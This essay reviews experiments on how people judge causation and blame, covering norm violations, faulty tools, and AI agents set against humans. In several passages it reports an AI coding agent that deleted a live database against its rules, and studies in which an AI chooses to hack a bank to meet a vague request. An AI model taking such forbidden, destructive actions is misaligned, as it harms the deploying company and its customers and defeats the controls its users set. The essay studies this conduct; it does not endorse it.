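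Samland and Waldmann's 2016 experiments support the account more directly. In *Causation and norms of proper functioning*, Phillips and Kominsky (2017) repeated one of them with 610 people and analysed the answers of the 439 who passed a comprehension check. In the scenario, Tom employs two gardeners, Alex and Benni, who have always used two fertilisers. Tom reads that combining fertilisers can damage plants and decides that both men should use only the first. Alex uses the first, but Benni uses the second, and the plants they both look after dry up.

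In different versions of the story, Benni made his choice because he ignored the instruction, because he mistook one fertiliser for the other, because Tom forgot to pass the instruction on, or because he believed a lie that Alex had told to get him into trouble. Some participants judged the gardeners, some their acts, and others the two chemicals.

In both studies, the broken rule affected judgments of the gardeners but not of the chemicals, and what Benni knew also mattered. In the replication, Benni's reason interacted with the type of question (p = 0.003). These results make sense if participants were judging who should be held accountable for the damage, because a chemical can't be held accountable and a deceived gardener has an excuse. They are hard to explain if participants were judging how the plants died, since the chemicals did the same thing in every version.

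Phillips and Kominsky offer another interpretation, that people may imagine Benni choosing differently but not the chemical behaving differently. Before asking about causes, the researchers asked whether it was relevant to consider what Benni, or the chemical, could have done differently. The answers followed a pattern similar to that of the causal judgments.

The two sets of answers were more strongly correlated for the gardeners (0.65) than for the chemicals (0.28). This difference is compatible with the accountability account, because asking what Benni could have done differently is close to asking whether he is at fault. The results for the gardeners alone therefore can't settle the dispute.

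### Tools that malfunction

If "caused" means "is answerable for", people shouldn't see a tool as more of a cause just because it is faulty. Phillips and Kominsky tested this with a story about a vending machine. Professor Smith always pulls the machine's red lever and an administrative assistant always pulls the black one. Later, a student who needs a pencil for a test can't get one. Phillips and Kominsky recruited 403 people and analysed answers from 258 of them.

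In one version, both levers properly release pencils and both people may take them. In another, the rules bar professors from taking pencils, and Smith knows it. In a third, Smith may use the machine and wants an eraser, but the red lever has a fault Smith doesn't know about and releases a broken pencil along with the eraser. Participants chose which person or lever had caused the student's problem, and could choose both.

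Participants tended to single out Smith rather than the red lever when Smith broke the rule, and the lever rather than Smith when the lever malfunctioned (p < 0.001 for both contrasts). Rarity can't explain the result, because the lever malfunctioned regularly and participants understood that it was likely to do so. In *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools*, Kominsky and Phillips (2019) again found that malfunctions affect judgments of artefacts much as immoral acts affect judgments of people.

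The lever story is weaker evidence because its malfunction version also changed what Smith wanted from the machine. The wire story avoids this problem because the wires differ only in where they are meant to be, and Gill and colleagues later found the same effect with wires. Together, these results are hard to reconcile with a pure accountability account. Its defenders could say that a lever is "answerable" in the sense that the fault lies in it, but then the account no longer explains why the chemicals were exempt. The results are also hard to explain with the culpable control model, unless people want to blame inanimate objects such as levers.

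Phillips and Kominsky also manipulated directly what people imagined. They gave 601 people the version in which nobody broke a rule and nothing malfunctioned, and asked some of them to think of ways the person, or the lever, could have acted differently. Doing this changed causal judgments in the same way that broken rules and malfunctions do.

No single account explains all of these findings. Imagined alternatives probably produce the basic effect, since it appears with objects and with good outcomes. Blame seems to add to the effect when the story involves a person, because it is otherwise hard to see why a missing cap would matter. Some participants probably also take the question to be about accountability.

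### When someone misleads an agent about its permissions

Suppose a company forbids its AI agent to delete storage, but an employee writes in the project's instructions that deletion is fine. The agent believes the note and deletes a live volume. None of the experiments above included an AI agent, but each account suggests how people would judge this case.

The accountability account predicts that people will rate the forbidden deletion as no more causal than a permitted one. If they think an agent can answer for its actions, the false note excuses it, as Alex's lie excused Benni. If they think it can't, the rule should never have affected its rating. To tell these two cases apart, researchers would also need a version in which the agent knows the rule and breaks it anyway.

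Under the culpable control model, much depends on how people feel about the agent. Most would presumably want to blame the employee who wrote the note and would exaggerate that person's role. But people who already resent AI systems might still exaggerate the agent's role. So might people who learn that the agent had earlier ignored an unrelated rule about code formatting, which corresponds to the green cap.

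It is harder to tell what the counterfactual account predicts. Güver and Kneer describe research by Lara Kirfel and Jonathan Phillips in which people who broke a rule unknowingly seemed no more causal than people who obeyed it. Kirfel and Phillips think that ignorance makes the act seem less abnormal, so readers don't imagine an alternative to it. If people judge an AI agent as they would judge a person, its ignorance should make it seem less causal too. If they judge it as a tool, they will ask whether it worked properly. An agent that acts on a false permission may be working as its makers intended, or it may be faulty because it should have verified the note. If a vendor advertises that its agent verifies such notes, the agent could therefore seem more causal when the verification fails.

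This flexibility lets the counterfactual account fit almost any result, unless researchers also measure which alternatives people consider.

### Why singling out the abnormal act might be useful

Knowing how the effect arises doesn't settle whether it is a mistake. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that the effect is useful because the abnormal factor is usually a good place to intervene. They give different reasons for different kinds of norm.

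For unusual events, they imagine a reviewer who rejects a paper because it uses the word "and" more than three times per page. The author could have found a more ordinary reviewer or avoided using the word. Either would have prevented this rejection, but only choosing a better reviewer is likely to help with the next paper.

In the pen story, the professor breaks a reasonable rule. The department could make sure the receptionist has a pen by stopping either the professor or the assistant from taking one, but stopping the assistant would be unfair because the assistant did nothing wrong.

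Norms of function are useful because other parts of a system rely on them. In another of their examples, Lauren is supposed to oil a factory's machines but forgets, and they break down. Jane could have oiled them, but giving her the task might disrupt her own work, and the two would have to keep checking who had done it. On a scale from zero to six, participants rated Lauren 3.34 as a cause of the breakdown and Jane 0.37.

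Hitchcock and Knobe claim only that the cause people choose tends to lead them toward a good intervention. The claim doesn't require that people consciously look for the best intervention, or that the cause they choose always identifies it.

Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, agrees that this idea explains many of people's choices, but shows that those choices don't always match the best interventions. In an experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard, a ball goes through a gate only if two other balls both get past their blockers and strike it. When both are blocked, the best way to get the first ball through in future is to target the blocker that usually stops its ball. But participants named each blocked ball about half the time.

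Woodward also points out that if a fire needs both a lit match and dry leaves, removing either one prevents it, so the rarity of matches is no reason to remove the match rather than the leaves. Rarity matters more to someone who wants to *start* a fire, because the match is usually what is missing. After an accident, people want to prevent another one, so they need some other reason to focus on the unusual act.

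Alicke argues that the effect is a bias because causation is a matter of fact, which dislike of a person can't change. The findings on irrelevant rules support this view. They also weaken the argument from usefulness, because enforcing the cap rule at the festival would not have prevented any burns. Most participants seem to have accepted this once they saw the two versions together.

### Testing both arguments on the database deletion

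The most obviously abnormal act in the PocketOS deletion was the agent's request, so Hitchcock and Knobe's argument would support making the agent obey its instructions. An agent that respected the purpose of its rules would also avoid many kinds of damage unrelated to storage or tokens.

But the pen story works only if someone can make the professor obey. PocketOS had given the agent rules, and they didn't stop it. Developers can train and test a model further, but they still can't be sure how it will behave when it next meets an unexpected obstacle. A cloud provider's software, by contrast, can reject any request that a token doesn't cover. Woodward points out that the ease of an intervention should count, and that rare things aren't always easy to change. Lightning is rarer than dry leaves, but nobody can stop it. An agent's overreach may be similarly hard to prevent, even if it is rare.

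Giving the token narrower permissions looks like a less disruptive fix. PocketOS needed the token only for web domains, so blocking it from deleting storage would have inconvenienced nobody. Railway let users restrict a token to one environment, but that would have prevented the deletion only if the domains and the live database were in different environments. Otherwise, Railway would have had to offer a more limited token.

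In a footnote, Hitchcock and Knobe compare their view with that of the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cause of a harm is whoever could have avoided it at the least cost. They add that their own criteria have nothing to do with economic cost. In the case of the deletion, Calabresi's test would make Railway the cause if it could have offered a narrower token cheaply, even if the agent's request was the most abnormal event that day.

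Hitchcock and Knobe could reply that the token was abnormal too. A token for managing domains isn't supposed to delete databases, so it violated a norm of function, as the red wire did. That seems right, and it would make the abnormal factor the one that is easy to fix. How useful people's judgments are would then depend on which norms they know about. Readers who learn that the agent broke its instructions, but not what the token was for, will probably look for the fix in the wrong place.

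The charge of bias is partly justified as well. The same request wiped the same volume whether the git rule covered the deletion or only came close to covering it. If people see the request as more of a cause on one reading of the rule than on the other, they are mistaken about the mechanism. But the reading matters for deciding what to fix. The rule needed software to enforce it on either reading, and if it didn't cover the deletion, it also needed rewriting. Woodward argues that choosing a cause and describing how an event came about answer different questions, and that both can have objective answers. On that view, the error is using the answer to one question as the answer to the other, as when an investigator treats the most blatant breach as a complete account of the failure.

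Following Güver and Kneer, one practical check is to compare an incident with a similar one in which nobody broke the rule. The Railway customer's mistaken deletion on 13 April is close to such a case. That customer meant to delete a volume but chose the wrong one, so a narrower token would probably not have helped. A delay before deletion would have given both customers a chance to recover their data.

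## Is an AI system that breaks a rule blamed as a person would be?

Most of the experiments so far were about people, and a few were about wires, levers and chemicals. An AI agent resembles both, since it is a component that a company installs but it also takes instructions and can go against them. Researchers have compared judgments of machines and people for about a decade, mostly in stories about car crashes. Some studies found that people blame a machine less than a person for the same failure, while others found that they blame the machine more or found no difference. Most of these studies measured blame or responsibility, and only some also measured causal judgments.

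### When only one party is at fault

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 participants in total. Their vignettes, about automated driving, medicine and military decisions, had two parties acting independently, and each party either followed a norm or violated it. In the first two studies, participants blamed norm violators more than norm followers, and this effect was no different for machines than for humans. In the third, more blame for one party went with less blame for the other, whichever of them was the machine. This looks like causal superseding with blame in place of causation. (As with causation, it doesn't mean that people divide a fixed amount.)

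Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines they see as autonomous to the same moral standards as humans. That may be slightly too strong, because the studies averaged about 210 participants each and could have missed a small difference between humans and machines. They would probably have detected a difference as large as the effect of breaking a norm.

Earlier research on cars with two drivers found a similar result. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described cars with a main driver and a second driver whose job is to step in if the main driver makes an error. Either could be a human or a machine. In one type of crash, the main driver correctly stays on course and the second driver swerves into a pedestrian. The 786 participants in the first study rated each driver from 0 to 100 on blame and on causing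 the death, and the researchers analysed the two ratings together. Making the mistake raised a driver's rating by 64 points. Human drivers were rated 2 points higher than mach ​ines, and that difference was not reliable after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

### When both parties are at fault

Awad and colleagues got a different result for their other type of crash, in which both drivers fail. The main driver stays on a course that will kill a pedestrian, and the second driver doesn't step in. Participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine in each of the first two studies.

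The gap seems to arise because people are lenient towards the machine. When machines filled both roles, their average rating was 68. A machine with a human partner was rated 57 as the main driver and 53 as the second driver for the same mistake. In the second study, a machine that drove alone was rated 76.

The size of the gap among the general public is less clear. It was 10.7 points when 375 people read the story as a realistic newspaper article. When the polling firm YouGov repeated that study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap was 2.6 points, which was still statistically reliable (p = 0.003). The representative sample is the better guide to public opinion, and it suggests that people are only slightly more lenient towards the machine.

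More recent experiments found that people held a human more responsible for harm when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another person. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, described a two-member team at a bank that had mishandled loans, for example by discriminating against applicants, and gave no reason to think that either member was more at fault. Across four studies with 1,801 participants, the difference was 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. It appeared even when participants had to imagine being that human. All four studies were about bank loans and none was preregistered, so it would be useful to test the effect in another setting.

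The necessity/sufficiency model can produce this whole pattern if people find it easier to imagine a human avoiding a mistake than a machine avoiding one. Suppose that P, the ease of imagining an act, is 0.1 for the human's failure and 0.3 for the machine's. The crash required both failures, so the formula for two necessary acts applies:

| Driver being judged | Other driver | Calculation | Causal strength |
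|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Machine | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.93 |
| Human | Human | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Machine | Human | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.73 |
| Machine | Machine | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.79 |

The human scores higher than the machine, and the machine scores lower beside a human than beside another machine, as Awad and colleagues found. The human also scores slightly higher beside a machine than beside another human, which matches the direction of Nyilasy and colleagues' result. When the second driver alone is at fault, swerving is enough to kill the pedestrian whatever the main driver does, so the model gives that act full strength whether a human or a machine did it. The values are only illustrative. To test this explanation, researchers would need to measure which alternatives participants imagine.

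### When the machine acts alone

The model doesn't explain why people would blame a machine more than a human, but Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that they did in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*. Each participant read about either human drivers or automated cars making the same mistakes. In the first study, 198 people judged six crashes each, and in the second, 317 people judged five each. Participants in both studies rated automated cars higher overall for both blame and causation, although the second study was inconclusive about blame in simple driving situations.

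The difference in blame between AI systems and people was small compared with the effect of the situation. In the second study, blame averaged about 73 points out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

These participants thought a machine driver was more likely than a human to make a mistake, though they answered after reading about several crashes, which may have affected what they said. Their answer counts against the idea that people see machines' mistakes as more abnormal because they expect machines to drive better than humans. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard without expecting them to meet it. If so, a machine's mistake could depart further than a human's from a prescriptive norm but less from a statistical one.

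The extra blame may also depend on how little people know about what happened. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, asked 2,647 people to investigate a collision at a busy intersection in which either a taxi driver or a self-driving car hits another car and injures its driver. After reading a first, deliberately inconclusive description, participants gave the self-driving car 64.0 points of blame out of 100 and the taxi driver 59.8.

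Participants then received five pieces of evidence, including whether the crash was intentional, whether it was foreseeable and whether the driver had tried to prevent it. Average blame rose to 72.9, and the difference between the self-driving car and the taxi driver disappeared. Participants were slightly more confident that the taxi driver had caused the crash (68.4) than that the car had (66.0). The study is therefore weak support for the view that people blame machines more, since it suggests that they do so when they have to guess and that the difference fades once they know more.

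*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) found less blame for a machine in a story about delegated authority. Jarvis manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that can make its own decisions. The researchers also varied whether Jarvis knows about the pollution and whether the pollution makes people ill. They analysed answers from 513 participants.

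Participants thought the act was about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a robot, an employee or a company. But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the other two. The type of agent had a small effect, accounting for about 4% of the variation in blame, compared with 22% for whether Jarvis knew about the pollution.

Participants also blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when rain diluted it and nobody was hurt. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after real harm, people look for a human to hold responsible instead of the robot. The evidence for this reversal is weak, since the p-value was 0.047 when the robot knew about the pollution and 0.078 when it didn't.

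### Advice from an AI, and robots that understand harm

Some AI systems only advise, and the person decides what to do. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, told 746 people about a driver with an AI assistant that gives warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. Although they described the assistant as a tool, they rated it 47 points more responsible for a crash when it had been active than when it had been inactive, and they rated the driver 28 points less responsible. They still rated the active assistant 68 points below the driver. When the driver avoided a crash, they rated the two about equally, so they gave the AI credit more readily than blame.

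A follow-up with 194 people removed the AI label from the warning system. This time, the device was not rated higher when it was active. Longin and colleagues conclude that responsibility is shared only when AI is involved. That is convincing for the device but less so for the driver. The driver's rating still fell by 17 points, although the drop was not statistically significant in their regression (p = 0.156). The two versions were also separate studies, so other differences between the participants may have contributed to the different results.

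Blame also depends on what people think an AI understands. In Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), 347 people each read about one of three versions of the potato-farming robot. The simplest has no concept of pollution or human health. The second has both concepts and can reason about what people think, and the third also has something like emotions. Every version is aware of a 20% chance that the fertiliser will pollute the groundwater, and uses it anyway. Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, which received similar blame ratings.

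Kneer and Stuart also asked how much blame Shill & Co. deserved for letting the robot manage the fields, a decision similar to granting an AI agent access. They conclude that people shift blame from the company to the robot when the robot is more capable, but the drop in the company's blame was not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The difference was clearer when participants judged how wrong the company's decision was. They considered it more wrong to hand the fields to the simplest robot than to a more capable one.

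### What could reconcile the findings

| Situation | Study | Who got more blame |
|---|---|---|
| One of two drivers errs | Awad and colleagues | Whoever erred, by 64 points; no reliable human-machine difference |
| Both drivers err | Awad and colleagues | The human, by 17 points at first and 2.6 in a representative sample |
| A lone driver errs | Franklin and colleagues | The machine, by a little |
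| A lone driver crashes, details unclear | Stojilović and colleagues | The machine, by 4 points |
| The same crash with more evidence | Stojilović and colleagues | No reliable difference |
| A farm manager's fertiliser makes people ill | Stuart and Kneer | The human or company, by a little |

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, also contrasts the findings of Awad and Franklin and notes that whether machines are blamed more or less than people depends on the comparison. The number of parties at fault is the best-supported explanation for part of the conflict, because Awad and colleagues varied it within one study. It can't explain all of it, because Franklin's machine and Stuart and Kneer's robot both acted alone, yet the results went in opposite directions.

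Having the last chance to prevent the harm does not seem to increase blame. When both drivers failed, the second driver, who had that chance, got 2 points less blame than the main driver in Awad and colleagues' first study and 7 points less in the second. The two studies with newspaper articles showed no reliable difference between the drivers. This fits the shared-computer experiment, where a broken rule mattered more than the order of events.

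A better candidate is how autonomous the machine seems. Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan gave 164 people stories about workplace failures involving a human and a robot, and asked them to divide the blame among the human, the robot and the environment. Shipman's *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, a press release from their university, reprints the abstract. Participants gave a non-autonomous robot almost as little blame as the environment, but they gave an autonomous robot almost as much as the human. (The press release itself goes further and states that people "usually blamed the robot" when it was autonomous, which doesn't match the abstract.)

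Perceived autonomy could explain several of the other results. Stojilović and colleagues' participants rated the self-driving car and the taxi driver as equally autonomous and blamed them equally. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants saw the AI teammate as less autonomous than a human one, and this difference statistically accounted for the extra responsibility they gave the human. Whether they thought the AI had a mind did not account for it.

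Other research suggests that perceiving a mind in an AI does matter. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports a study from Sookmyung Women's University in South Korea, in which seeing an AI as human-like led people to blame it more and the people involved less. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covered 36 studies and concluded that human-like behaviour can lead people to treat a machine as a moral agent. Perceived autonomy and perceived humanity probably overlap, since a machine described as making its own decisions also sounds more like a person.

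But giving a machine more freedom doesn't always make people hold it more responsible. In *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), 260 people judged a hospital AI that wrongly gave low priority to a patient, who then died. Some read that a nurse had to authorise each of the AI's decisions, others that the nurse intervened only when necessary, and others that the nurse had no control once the system was running. Participants rated the AI almost equally responsible in all three versions. Human supervision may therefore affect people's judgments differently from the AI's independence in choosing an action. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments that vary this independence more directly.

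The results may also depend on whether participants can blame anyone behind the machine. Stojilović and colleagues asked about other parties at the end of their study. The average ratings were:

| Party | Self-driving car crashed | Taxi driver crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi company | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| Manufacturer | 65.7 | Not asked |
| Programmer | 70.9 | Not asked |
| Driving instructor | Not asked | 21.1 |
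| Injured driver of the other car | 26.3 | 20.9 |

People who blame the machine may also blame its makers. The programmer got nearly as much blame as drivers did on average, and the company got about twice as much as a company that employed a human driver. Participants judged the car first, so the study can't show whether they would have blamed it less if they could have blamed the programmer before judging it.

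Franklin's participants rated only the driver, so anyone who wanted to blame a carmaker had to do it by blaming the car. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, a set of experiments on how people blame authorities and subordinates, raises a similar concern that people who see harm look for someone to blame and may choose the only target they are offered. But Stuart and Kneer also asked only about Jarvis, and their participants blamed the robot less. Perhaps some people rate the machine high as a way to blame its maker, while others rate it low because they hold the maker responsible instead. Awad and colleagues noticed that participants gave similar ratings to a car and its maker, which suggests that many people don't carefully separate the two.

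Zhou (2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared people's interactions with artificial agents and with humans, and found that people attributed less agency and responsibility to the artificial agents. Because the review covers far more than accidents and broken rules, it doesn't settle how people judge a machine that has clearly done something wrong.

### How closely the stories resemble an agent with access

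None of these studies describes an agent that has valid credentials and does something its user forbade. Each shares some features with that case.

The study by Meier and colleagues comes closest to the case of an agent breaking a rule, because it varied whether the human and the machine each followed a norm. But the two acted independently, whereas here the agent can act only because a human gave it access. Stuart and Kneer's robot is closer in this respect, since a company gave it control of the fields, but it broke no stated instruction because nobody had told it not to use the fertiliser. Longin's assistant could only give warnings, which makes it more like an agent that suggests a command for an engineer to run.

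The two types of crash that Awad and colleagues studied correspond roughly to two views of an incident like the PocketOS deletion. If people think PocketOS stored its token sensibly and only the agent did something wrong, the case resembles the crash in which a second driver overrides a correct decision. They will probably blame the agent much as they would blame a contractor who did the same. If they think PocketOS was also at fault because it was careless with the token, they may be somewhat more lenient towards the agent than they would be towards a contractor.

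The comparison is imperfect because a human driver who fails to step in is present at the crash and has a duty to watch the road. PocketOS created its token before the incident and didn't see the deletion request. That distance might protect a deployer from blame. However, *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) found that people held users of driverless cars responsible for accidents because they expected the users to foresee what could happen, not because they thought the users had more control over the driving. People could expect the same foresight from a company that connects an agent to its systems, even if nobody there was watching when the agent acted.

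## How does blame move when the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means?

In most of the stories so far, a person and a machine had similar jobs, such as driving the same car. But when a company uses an AI agent, the company asks for a result and the agent works out how to get it. María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado report five experiments on this arrangement in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. They recruited British and American participants online, and every participant read about the same crime.

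In the basic story, a user named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". He doesn't mention banks or ask for anything illegal. The AI considers various options, decides that hacking is best, and breaks into hundreds of accounts, costing the bank and its clients millions of dollars. Participants rated Henry and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could score both high or both low.

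The 50 people in the first experiment rated the AI as more of a cause of the losses than Henry (80.4 against 42.2). They also blamed the AI more (78.4 against 45.0) and thought it was better placed to foresee the losses (67.9 against 38.1).

A blame rating of 45 is quite high for someone who made an innocent request. Perhaps some participants doubted that the request was innocent, and there is some reason for doubt. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so lying earned them more. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Of those who told a machine exactly what to report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. But when people only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

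People can therefore use a vague goal to get misconduct without asking for it. But the dial made the choice between honesty and profit obvious, unlike Henry's request. When Köbis and colleagues let people write instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter said they had asked for cheating, similar to the share with explicit rules.

### Three levels of AI agency

In the second experiment, Carro and Lagnado varied how much Henry decided. At low AI agency, the human sets both the goal and the means. Henry, now a "malicious user", tells the AI to make money by infiltrating the bank's accounts. At medium AI agency, the human sets the goal and the AI chooses the means, as in the basic story. At high AI agency, the AI sets both. Henry tells it only that he has political projects and wants to fund a campaign, and the AI infers that money would give it influence and hacks the bank.

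Between 50 and 60 people read each version. Their average ratings were:

| AI agency | User: cause | User: blame | AI: cause | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82.0 | 86.8 | 62.2 | 47.5 |
| Medium | 50.9 | 49.7 | 79.5 | 73.8 |
| High | 48.1 | 49.4 | 78.2 | 73.2 |

Participants saw Henry as the main cause when he ordered the hacking, and the AI as the main cause when it chose the hacking itself. Ratings of cause and blame mostly moved together, but when the AI had low agency, its blame rating was about 15 points below its causal rating. Many people seem to think that an AI can help cause a crime by following an order without being equally at fault.

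The ratings hardly differed between medium and high agency, so it apparently mattered who chose to hack the bank, but not who first wanted the money. The high-agency story isn't a clean test of this, because Henry still told the AI that he needed funds, so the goal was partly his.

Other evidence suggests that responsibility shifts more steadily from the human to the AI as the AI's involvement grows. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people judged a legal decision in which the AI's involvement was low, moderate or high. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87, while ratings of the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76. The study varied the AI's part in the decision, not who set the goal, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result. But it is too early to conclude that extra AI agency stops mattering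 once an agent chooses its own means.

People who use agents draw a similar line between setting things up and choosing what to do. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes users of AI companions that can act without a prompt. One user, who had scheduled when her companion woke up, regarded the routine as hers and what the companion then did as its own choice.

### The user's intentions

Between the low-agency and medium-agency conditions, the AI gained the choice of means, but Henry also stopped being a criminal. His causal rating fell by 31 points, and either change could explain the drop.

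In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) described a case involving only humans, in which Adam instructs Ben to attack Veronica and she dies of her injuries. When 90 participants rated the two men freely, Ben scored 89.9 as a cause of her death and Adam scored 75.0. Their blame scores were closer, at 91.0 for Ben and 83.4 for Adam.

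In a later study with 136 people, the researchers varied whether each man meant Veronica to die. When Adam had ordered a killing, participants rated him 88.9 and Ben 91.8, which was not a reliable difference. When Adam had only told Ben to "rough up" Veronica, they rated Adam 80.3 and Ben 95.4. Whether Ben meant to kill her didn't affect how participants judged the two men relative to each other.

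In one version of this story, a human exceeds the request: Adam asks Ben for a beating, and Ben decides to kill. People judged Adam somewhat more leniently because he hadn't intended a killing, but he still scored about 80, while Henry scored only 51 after his AI exceeded his request. Adam had asked for a crime and Henry had not, so much of Henry's lower score may come from the innocence of his request rather than from the freedom he gave the AI.

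The bank experiments don't include a version in which Henry tells the AI to steal money and lets it choose how, which would settle this question. If his rating stayed near 82, that would show that his intentions matter more than who chose the means.

### Swapping the human and the AI

Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles. In one story, a "rogue" AI tells Henry to make money by infiltrating the bank, and he does. In the other, the AI tells him only to make money quickly, and he decides to hack the bank. The table compares these roughly 160 participants' answers with those from the second experiment.

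| Story | Instructor: cause / blame | Hacker: cause / blame |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 82.0 / 86.8 | 62.2 / 47.5 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 56.3 / 57.3 | 84.4 / 87.1 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50.9 / 49.7 | 79.5 / 73.8 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 27.4 / 25.9 | 92.7 / 93.9 |

Participants rated Henry, the human, above 80 whether he gave the criminal order or obeyed it. Following an order seems to partly excuse an AI, but not a person. When the instruction was vague, participants rated the hacker higher than the one who gave the instruction, by 65 points when the hacker was human but only 29 when it was an AI.

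The researchers suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous, which is also how Nyilasy and colleagues explained why people gave extra responsibility to an AI's human teammate. This explanation is plausible, but the swap changed more than who played which role. AI systems exist to carry out requests, while a person has no particular reason to obey a chatbot, so participants could reasonably have seen Henry's obedience as more of a choice. In the swapped stories, the AI also wants to fund its own political campaign, which some participants may have found hard to take seriously.

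The comparison is also between two separate experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned to the stories being compared. Those in the later experiment were about seven years older on average.

### Adding a developer

The fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In the low-agency story, the developer's security tests had shown that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them. The developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the medium-agency story, the developer had not tested the AI to the standards of the time, and experts said the developer could have anticipated the failure with proper tests.

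| Party | Developer ignored its tests, user ordered the hacking: cause / blame | Developer skipped proper tests, AI chose the hacking: cause / blame |
|---|---|---|
| User | 85.7 / 87.5 | 38.1 / 36.4 |
| AI | 54.3 / 49.2 | 73.3 / 68.5 |
| Developer | 77.9 / 77.8 | 81.8 / 82.2 |

The developer received high ratings in both stories, even though it acted long before the crime. When the AI chose the hacking, participants blamed the developer more than the AI (p = 0.004). The difference between the developer's and the AI's causal ratings fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). The detailed results show that the developer got the most blame here, although a sentence in the paper's discussion reads as if the AI did.

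Developers also receive high ratings in cases other than bank hacking. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025) told 298 people about a patient who harmed herself after talking to either an AI therapist or a human one, and varied how much empathy the therapist showed. Participants rated a human therapist who showed little or moderate empathy as more of a cause than the person who had trained him. Their ratings of the AI therapist and its developer did not differ reliably at any level of empathy. Qiao and colleagues suggest that people may see a closer link between a developer and its AI than between a trainer and an employee.

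Carro and Lagnado conclude that people judged the developer similarly whether it ignored its test results or failed to test properly. Neither the causal ratings nor the blame ratings differed reliably between the two stories, though participants rated the losses as more foreseeable to the developer who had seen the results (80.8) than to the one who hadn't done proper tests (61.7). But the stories also differ in who chose the crime. A malicious user could have drawn attention away from the developer who ignored its tests, through causal superseding, and so hidden a harsher view of that developer. Testing whether people really treat the two failures alike would require changing only the developer's conduct.

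### Does the developer take blame away from the user?

According to the paper's abstract, the developer's presence reduced causal ratings of the user but not of the AI, though the appendix supports a much weaker claim.

At low agency, adding the developer made no reliable difference to how much participants blamed Henry or saw him as a cause. At medium agency, his causal rating fell from 50.9 to 38.1 (p = 0.040) and his blame from 49.7 to 36.4 (p = 0.044). The AI's ratings also fell, by about 6 points for cause and 5 for blame, but not reliably. The researchers found no interaction for cause or blame, so they did not show that adding the developer affected Henry's ratings more than the AI's.

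Other changes to the story make even the drop in Henry's blame hard to interpret. In the version without the developer, which came from the second experiment, Henry wanted money for his political campaign. The version with the developer leaves the campaign out. It also should have made Henry look worse, because it adds that he went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, although the developer expected users to watch it closely.

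The first experiment is a better baseline because its story has no campaign. Compared with that experiment, Henry's causal rating fell by 4 points and the AI's by 7, while blame fell by about 9 points for Henry and 10 for the AI. Henry's ratings fell no more than the AI's, so these figures don't support the idea that blaming a developer reduces blame for users in particular. This comparison is also imperfect because it again involves separate groups of people.

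When Henry ordered the hacking, adding the developer to the story did raise people's rating of how likely the losses would have been without him, from about 24 to 58.8 out of 100. They may have reasoned that someone else would have exploited an AI with a known weakness. Yet they rated Henry 85.7 as a cause, so people can evidently see someone as a major cause of a harm they think would probably have happened anyway.

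### Splitting the AI into two parts

An AI agent usually combines a language model, which interprets the request and plans what to do, with software that carries out the plan. In the PocketOS deletion, the language model was Anthropic's Claude and the software was the rest of Cursor. In their fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the bank-hacking AI this way and asked participants to rate the language model and the acting component separately.

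When Henry ordered the hacking, splitting the AI into an acting component and a language model made little difference. Henry scored 88.7 as a cause, the acting component 56.7 and the language model 51.8. But when the AI chose the hacking, Henry's causal rating was 25.0, about half the 50.9 he got when the story presented the AI as one system. His blame rating fell from 49.7 to 28.2. Unlike the developer's effect, this drop also appears when the first experiment is the baseline. Henry's cause and blame ratings were both about 17 points lower than in that experiment, and differences of that size are unlikely to be due to chance.

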